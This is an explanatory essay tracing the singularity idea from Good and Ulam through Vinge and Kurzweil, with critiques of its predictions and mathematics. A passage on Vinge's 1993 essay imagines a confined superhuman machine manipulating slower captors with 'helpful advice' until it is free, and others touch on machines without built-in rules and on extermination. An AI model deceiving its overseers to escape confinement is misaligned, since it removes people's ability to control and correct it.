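# The technological singularity of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, and how its claims have been assessed

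## Where the idea came from and the three claims it combines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than any human's drives change faster than people can follow. In most accounts, that intelligence comes from artificial intelligence (AI), though in some it comes from enhanced human brains or from people working in very close union with computers. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the idea. Both drew on an older argument by the British statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than people at designing machines would design machines better than itself.

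Writers use "singularity" for at least three claims. Kurzweil claims that technology improves at an accelerating pace along curves that a forecaster can extend. Vinge claims that people cannot foresee what happens once minds greater than theirs exist. Good claims that a machine would start a rapid series of ever better machines. Evidence for one claim can be of little use for another. For example, a chart of falling computer prices bears directly on Kurzweil's claim but hardly at all on whether a machine could design its own successor.

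### From an obituary to a popular book

People imagined something like the singularity well before it had that name. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues trace the idea back to Hegel and find the closest match in the American writer Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of technology and suggested measuring progress by the coal that a society burns. His 1909 essay contained what is probably the earliest picture of history as a curve bending up towards a vertical line, and his formulae put the end of the curve at about 2025.

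The word "singularity" appeared half a century later, in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, who died in February 1957, was a fellow mathematician who did early work on game theory and computing, and he had been Ulam's friend for 25 years. One sentence of the obituary describes a conversation about ever faster technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

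Later writers often attribute this sentence to von Neumann. Eden and colleagues, for instance, write that he "is quoted as saying" it. But the sentence is Ulam's narration. It has no quotation marks, while the remark just before it, in which von Neumann worries that humanity may lose its curiosity about science, does. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), which the Institute for Advanced Study keeps with Ulam's first draft, show that the sentence had the same wording in December 1957. The obituary therefore leaves it unclear whether the phrase is von Neumann's or Ulam's.

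The sentence also does not mention machines that think, an idea that other people supplied. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints the passage. Turing did not explain in detail how machines would surpass humans.

Good (1962) described a sequence of machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The first would have the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People would then educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, and explained in a note that "explosive"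 meant far faster than science had ever moved.

Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) put the argument in the form people still repeat. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* (2010) brought the subject to academic philosophy, says Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time.

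Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, reprinted in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. A short opinion column in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge was partly complaining about a problem for science fiction writers. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

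Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Von Neumann had used the word "singularity" but appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the idea, and without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

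Vinge repeated the distinction in the 2001 interview. By his account, both men expected the future to become unknowable, von Neumann because technology would be so advanced and Vinge because it would have created something smarter than people. This is a fair reading of Ulam's sentence, but a single secondhand sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. The same obituary describes von Neumann's late interest in the nervous system and in a general theory of automata, so he may have had thinking machines in mind during the conversation.

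Kurzweil added measurements to the idea and brought it to a much larger audience. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out a "law of accelerating returns", a general theory of why technology speeds up. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended its trend curves to predict a singularity in 2045, and Kurzweil kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Chalmers credits Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book with popularising the term, and Eden and colleagues call Kurzweil's book the best-known defence of the idea.

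In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) offers two analogies for the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Eden and colleagues think the physical analogy did more to attract people. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary that hides whatever happens inside from an outside observer and is also a point of no return. The comparison suits Vinge's claim very well but Kurzweil's much less, because Kurzweil describes a smooth trend, which has no such boundary.

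### Three kinds of growth

Nearly everyone in this history speaks of acceleration, but growth can accelerate in different ways. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so it does not accelerate. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

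An argument that Chalmers calls the "speed explosion" is an example of the hyperbolic kind. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, published it in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves computer programs as capable as people. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years.

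The table sets this process beside the other kinds of growth. Each column starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the one before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
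| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

Someone who had only the figures for the start and for year two could not tell which column they came from. Anyone looking for a singularity in historical data faces the same difficulty. The exponential column also has no special point. It passes a thousand in year 20 and a million in year 40, and every stretch of the curve has the same shape as the one before it, on a larger scale. An exponential trend contains no singularity in the mathematical sense, though people use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows quickly. Anyone who predicts a singularity from such a trend needs a further reason why the trend should end in a break.

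The best-known exponential trend in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly a thousandfold in twenty. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, first described the trend in 1965. It is a pattern in one industry's history, and no known principle of physics requires it to continue. Writers on the singularity often stretch it to cover the speed of computers or the price of a calculation, but it describes only transistor counts, and the other quantities need not change at the same pace.

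### Where the three claims conflict

By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools of thought. For each school, Yudkowsky (2007) separated a modest core claim from a strong one, and this distinction is the most useful part of the scheme.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, and that people tend to underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

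Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to the "event horizon" school, or more plainly the "prediction horizon" school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all the technology of the last hundred thousand years, and that if something better than a human brain takes over the work, the result will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version says that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, will move next, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. On this view, the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge is quoted on an Elon University page as saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, but in his 2005 slides he describes them as only less knowable than before.

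Good and Yudkowsky both argue for an intelligence explosion, so Yudkowsky is classifying a debate in which he takes a side. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process feeds itself and rapidly reaches superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond any human's, before it meets a physical limit.

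The core claims are compatible. Technology may well be speeding up, smarter minds may well make the world strange, and such minds would probably be good at making even smarter ones. But the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. This forecaster is predicting the work of superhuman minds, which is impossible according to the strong horizon claim. The forecast also assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace human engineers set, but under the strong explosion claim that pace would jump once faster and smarter designers took over. The table gives a rough idea of the gap. After three and three-quarter years, a forecaster using the exponential column expects 3.7, but the hyperbolic column has already reached 16.

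Yudkowsky does not spell out the remaining conflict, which is between the horizon and the explosion. Anyone who says that self-improving machines will surge to superintelligence is already predicting something about what minds greater than ours will do. If the future beyond such minds were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that this surge would happen.

How much these conflicts matter depends on where the extrapolation stops. In his 1993 essay, Vinge uses all three claims without contradicting himself because he applies them in sequence. He takes the steady improvement of hardware as his main reason for expecting superhuman intelligence within thirty years, adopts Good's runaway for what happens next, and declares the models useless beyond that. According to Eden and colleagues, Kurzweil agrees that people may be unable to comprehend superintelligent minds, and that the singularity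 is therefore a barrier to prediction. Yet he also extends the trend curves past the arrival of such minds. To hold both views, a person has to say which features of the future stay predictable and why.

The claims also depend on different facts. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, that would weaken the strong claim about accelerating change, but Good's argument would survive as long as better software could still make machines smarter. Even if every curve in Kurzweil's books held for another thirty years, that would not show that a machine can start a chain reaction of better machines, since human engineers working steadily could have produced the same curves.

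Yudkowsky finds it "very annoying" when people mash the schools together. He is also impatient with definitions that have no argument behind them. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist group, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't explain why the moment should matter. He says Vinge's horizon was the first meaning of the word. The *Omni* column supports this for the technological term, but Ulam's sentence is a quarter of a century older, and it combines accelerating change with a loose kind of horizon and does not mention a greater mind.

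### Narrower definitions

Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity" from a strict one. In the loose sense, it is any case of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which is close to what Ulam reported. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. His example starts with the speed explosion, in which each new machine is twice as fast as its designer, and adds the assumption that each is also 10% more intelligent. After four years there would have been infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level.

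Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics, as physicists now understand them, rule out the process literally reaching infinity, and that a limited supply of energy would do so even in a universe without either theory. But human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could far surpass people and still be finite. Chalmers therefore settles on a moderate sense of "singularity", which he takes to be the core one: an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or any infinity. This sense is precise enough to argue about step by step, but it leaves out much of what Kurzweil's readers understand by the word.

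To define the singularity broadly enough to cover the whole literature, Eden and colleagues looked for what accounts of it had in common. They found acceleration and discontinuity, and proposed that a text is about a technological singularity if and only if it describes both. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the idea of a singularity, divides their definition into three parts. A singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a break in human history.

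A lot of the disagreement starts with which quantity is supposed to be accelerating. Eden and colleagues list some of the candidates. Kurzweil uses the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. The economist Robin Hanson uses the rate of economic growth. Alvin Toffler, in the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, used the total output of goods and services, which was doubling every fifteen years in advanced societies, with doubling times that were getting shorter. Other writers count milestones in evolution or measure the flow of energy through a system. These quantities don't always change together. Calculations can become a thousand times cheaper while the economy grows at its usual few per cent a year, so whether anything is accelerating can depend on the quantity chosen.

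The break in history is defined just as loosely. In some of the accounts that Eden and colleagues collected, it takes a few hours, and in others it takes years. The longer it takes, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary period of rapid change such as the Industrial Revolution.

In *The Technological Singularity*, Eden (2016) later narrowed the definition by adding a third common characteristic, superintelligence (artificial or posthuman), to acceleration and discontinuity. This brings the definition closer to the view of Vinge, who had insisted on superhuman minds from the start. It also excludes some precursors, including *Future Shock* and the sentence in Ulam's obituary, which describe acceleration and discontinuity but no mind greater than a human one.

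## Vinge's argument that prediction fails beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity because he thought it would make the future impossible to predict. In his 1993 essay, he argues that advances in computer hardware will lead to superhuman intelligence, which will in turn create a world that people cannot model.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better computer hardware, and the fourth is biological improvement of the brain. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge expected this trend to bring superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He was more confident because there were several routes and only one has to work.

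The second step starts from an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which individuals with harmful traits leave fewer offspring. People can imagine the result of an action and drop a bad idea without trying it, which Vinge thinks lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that simulated the results of actions at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. People would have to discard their models of the world, a point Vinge calls the singularity.

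The analogy supports a speed-up better than it supports unpredictability. Humans gained an ability that other animals mostly lack, but the machines in this passage only do what people already do, faster. For the future to become unknowable, the machines would also have to think in some new way.

### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge makes this distinction himself when explaining why he thinks nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He imagines a prisoner who can talk only to captors who think a million times more slowly, so a year of the prisoner's thought feels like half a minute to them. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands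 of years of thinking at this speed.

"Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but he doubts that this would produce a single human insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

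Vinge admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and remain separate selves. His best guess is that strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. He thinks ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world because they assume isolated, unchanging minds.

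Vinge's claim that prediction fails depends on this stronger kind of mind. A person with enough time could follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind, and much of what psychologists know about people would still apply to it. But Vinge's main evidence is the hardware trend, which leads most directly to speed. Faster chips alone would produce a faster dog's mind, and Vinge says much less in the essay about who or what would do the rewiring.

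### Competition and intelligence amplification

Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. He uses the same reasoning against building rules of conduct into machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

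Vinge's case for inevitability is weakest at the last advance, the one that creates superhuman intelligence. Competitors want machines they can control, but Vinge says that a superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have little to gain from building one. It might still build one, though, because nobody may recognise the last advance in time. Vinge expects the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who may think they are only adjusting parameters. But then his case for inevitability depends on ignorance as well as competition, and good warning signs would weaken it.

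Vinge later showed some unease about this kind of argument. Replying to Yudkowsky in 1998, he noted that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true, but added that such claims are sometimes true.

Vinge hoped that even if people could not prevent the singularity, they might influence how it began through intelligence amplification, using technology to make people smarter instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was probably much easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He also thought it was well under way, though few of the people involved recognized their work as intelligence amplification. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

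Vinge's suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He expected the internet to advance fastest. He also considered direct links to the nervous system. A connection carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but using it would require placing a huge number of electrodes precisely.

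Vinge had hoped to find amplification clearly safer than AI, but he could not show that it was. It might create a "sinister elite" of enhanced people, and humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression that a newly designed machine might lack. In his 2005 slides, Vinge gives a more practical reason to favour amplification. He distinguishes a soft takeoff, lasting years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. Amplified researchers would have a better chance of keeping up with events, even if they could not slow them down.

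Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely. In a 2008 essay quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, he based this view partly on how fast malicious software such as the Slammer worm had spread. The worm is weak evidence, because it copied itself quickly but did not improve its own design.

### Signs that the singularity is not coming

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, some participants estimated that the largest computers of the time had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the hardware of the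 time.

If this last group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

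In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) reported that the fastest computers had reached petaflop speeds, or a thousand trillion calculations per second, and still seemed to be on the track that Moravec had projected. By his reading, then, hardware progress had not levelled off. That counts in favour of superhuman machines being possible, but it is not evidence about whether people could predict what such machines would do.

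By 1998 Vinge had come to see software as the likelier obstacle. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If making hardware a thousand times more powerful adds three units of effectiveness, the next thousandfold increase adds only three more. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore produce only linear growth in software's effectiveness. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording "a bungle" because it left undefined how to measure effectiveness.

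The rule did suggest watching how programs are made. If programmers went on specifying every step of a program, Vinge would bet on stagnation. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Today's leading AI systems fit the second description fairly well, since they are neural networks that engineers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

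Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, built a scenario around the software problem, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. By 2040, the singularity still hasn't happened, and elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking why.

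Vinge saw three ways history might continue from there. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers go back to threatening each other with nuclear destruction, and civilisation may not survive. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people who stay young for centuries give society a longer memory. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. This would require launch costs, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, to fall at least tenfold.

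Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He left it out of the talk because the audience had come to hear about long-term thinking, and he believed that a singularity makes this impractical almost by definition. In his view, events after a singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

### What people can still predict

Vinge expects the world to become unintelligible only after superhuman minds exist, so he would predict an intelligible world until then. This answers an objection to the prediction horizon from the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. In a 2004 talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), which promotes long-term thinking, Sterling called the singularity an ageing "end-of-history notion" and pointed out that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible.

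Vinge's critics had raised more serious objections six years earlier. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' email list. The most common complaint was about Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to hearing a different objection, that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person.

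Hanson disputed the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people already have general theories of language, computation and economic behaviour that apply to many possible minds. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has, rather than impossible to predict beyond some point.

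The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. A butterfly knows nothing about butterfly collectors, but it avoids large animals, which often saves it. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

Physics sets firmer limits on what a superhuman mind could do. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that no mind is likely to send signals faster than light. Nor could one build a device that copies an unknown quantum state, a limit that researchers found in 1982 using equations known since the 1920s. Existing theories may imply more limits that no one has noticed yet. But such limits only rule things out, and most people would want to know about the politics or economics of a world with superhuman minds. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about those.

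The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and made some positive predictions. If many independent minds competed, economic reasoning should predict some of what they did. A superhuman mind would also probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and shape the world to fit its values. Since people would build the first such minds, forecasters might predict a good deal from the builders' values. This works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake, in which case a forecast based on their intentions would be wrong about nearly everything.

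Bostrom's best point was that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Vinge's own advice is open to this objection, because he recommends amplifying human intelligence in the hope of a better outcome. He must therefore believe that people can predict something about the outcome from how the transition begins.

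In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He defended a milder claim, that superhuman minds would bring a different kind of progress, which people could understand less well than earlier advances. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but he found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on vastly better unconscious processing. To an observer, such a mind would look like someone with extraordinary intuition.

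Vinge did not hold the milder claim consistently. In 2005 he called the future beyond the singularity "less knowable", but two years later he made the flatworm comparison. In 2010 he said that people knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, though they might have learned something about the period leading up to it.

The case for total unpredictability also has a logical flaw. *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry on the reasoning and AI discussion site LessWrong, gives the usual argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence. At most, this shows that people cannot predict everything such a mind does, and they might still predict some of it.

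*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, points out that Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its exact moves but knew that it would try to win. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, says that the more confident people are in a chess program's strength, the surer they become that it will win and the less sure they become of its next move.

People may therefore be unable to predict a superhuman mind in detail, but they could still predict something about it. Chess is an unusually favourable example, though, because the programmers chose Deep Blue's goal and the rules fixed what counted as winning. Someone who did not know a superhuman mind's goal could not use its skill to predict the result. The minds that Vinge imagines, which merge and divide, might not even keep the same goals for long. People might then be able to predict only that such minds would stay within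 the limits set by physics, and to make a few forecasts that hold only if the minds have certain goals.

Vinge himself made such a forecast in his 2010 notes. He suggested that machines should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to any being and humans would make a good backup. When he had made a similar point at the 2007 talk, the host asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). His argument assumes that the machines want to survive and cannot make a better backup.

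## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge took the steady improvement of computer hardware as given and asked what would follow from it, whereas Kurzweil tries to explain why hardware improves. In his law of accelerating returns, he claims that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up over time. If he is right, Moore's law is one episode in a much longer trend, and computing power will keep growing after Moore's law ends. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives both the argument and its mathematics.

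### The claimed mechanism

The law is based on positive feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that the next stage uses to progress faster. In biology, Kurzweil's main example is DNA, which recorded successful designs so that later organisms could build on them. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took only tens of millions. The same feedback occurs in computing, where designers first drew their machines on paper and later had computers work out many of the details.

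Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, and it improves faster still. He concludes that growth is "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time therefore keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so unlike hyperbolic growth, double exponential growth doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

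Kurzweil accepts that growth rates will stay finite and that the curve contains no mathematical break. He uses "singularity" to mean a stretch of the curve so steep that people with unenhanced brains cannot keep up. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares it to the event horizon around a black hole rather than to a point of infinite density.

The feedback argument shows that progress can speed up, but not that it must. Better tools shorten the next step only if they improve by a larger factor than the difficulty increases. Kurzweil assumes that they do, although Moore's law itself has needed more and more researchers to sustain it.

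Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years. The same method produces his claim that the first 25 years will contain a century of progress, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. But this method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the totals are about 14,800 years for the century and 67 for the first 25 years, though Kurzweil also thinks the doubling itself is getting faster, which would raise both.

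The bigger problem is that Kurzweil's unit for the rate of progress is the time a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of method, takes. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a later statement of the law, Kurzweil (2004) says that the printing press took about a century to come into wide use, while mobile phones and the web took only a few years. These examples show that people adopt some inventions faster than they used to, but they do not give a quantity of progress that anyone could add up over a century.

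### Five kinds of computer

Kurzweil's best evidence is the history of computing, which he divides into five paradigms. The first was the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Relay machines came second, followed by vacuum-tube computers, including the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The fourth paradigm was transistor computers, which were used in the first space launches, and the fifth was integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law.

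Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The trend curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

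Kurzweil explains the continuity by arguing that as each method nears its limit, pressure to replace it builds and investment moves to a new one. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios, a small market where the transistor's advantages mattered most.

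The plot is good evidence that the growth of computing power began before the microchip, but weaker evidence of a law. It covers only four changes of paradigm, all in one technology, and its 49 machines over a century average about one every two years. Kurzweil also chose famous machines, which may be famous because they were ahead of their time.

Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional computing, to take over, with carbon nanotubes as one candidate material. As he also expected, today's AI chips carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, but they are still made of silicon.

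### The mathematics, line by line

The appendix to the 2001 essay has a simple model with two main quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. C₁, C₂ and so on are constants.

Kurzweil first assumes that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), or V = C₁W. He calls this conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, if a better circuit doubles a machine's speed and a better chip layout doubles it again, the machine becomes four times as fast.

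The second assumption is W = C₂∫V dt. Knowledge accumulates, and the amount that people add at any moment is proportional to the computing power they have. Putting the two together gives

dW/dt = C₁C₂W.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(kt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and k is C₁C₂. V grows at the same rate. Kurzweil calls this result a "regular Moore's law". (His version starts the integral from zero knowledge, and by his own equation zero knowledge would stay at zero. The model needs a starting stock, which is easy to add.)

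The prediction of exponential growth depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If the rate of discovery rose with the square root of V, doubling computing power would make discovery only 41% faster instead of twice as fast. Even with the feedback loop, knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

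To get double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. New knowledge now depends on how much computing the world has in total, so W = C₂∫NV dt and

dW/dt = C₁C₂NW.

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it grows exponentially as N does. If spending grows at the rate n, the solution is W = W₀exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)], which is a double exponential.

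Kurzweil's assumptions do imply double exponential growth, but his algebra gives a different result. His final formula is V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which he calls a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), whose growth rate rises only linearly.

| Version of the model | Growth rate of computing power | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
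| Discovery proportional to the square root of computing power | Falls | Roughly the square of time |
| Discovery proportional to computing power | Constant | Exponential |
| Kurzweil's printed final formula | Rises in a straight line | Exponential in t² |
| Discovery proportional to computing power times growing spending | Rises exponentially | Double exponential |

Kurzweil does not use the faulty formula for his forecasts. He fits a separate curve to the historical machines, in which $1,000 buys this many calculations per second:

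10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential. It gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion per second in 2000. Its implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 10 to 11 months in 2026.

Extending Kurzweil's curve to 2100 gives about 10⁵⁸ calculations per second for $1,000. A reader who defended Kurzweil in the comments on a 2005 review put the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer at about 10⁵⁰, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd. The curve passes that figure around 2090. To stay on the curve within that limit, a $1,000 computer in 2100 would have to weigh at least 100,000 tonnes, yet Kurzweil says computing will not approach the limits of matter and energy this century.

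### From computing power to intelligence

Cheap computing matters to the singularity only if it leads to intelligence. Kurzweil first estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023.

Kurzweil argues that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the date moves back by only about nine years, and if it does a billion times more, by about 24. These delays are short because he assumes double exponential growth. If computing power doubled steadily every 18 months, the same errors would cause delays of about 15 and 45 years.

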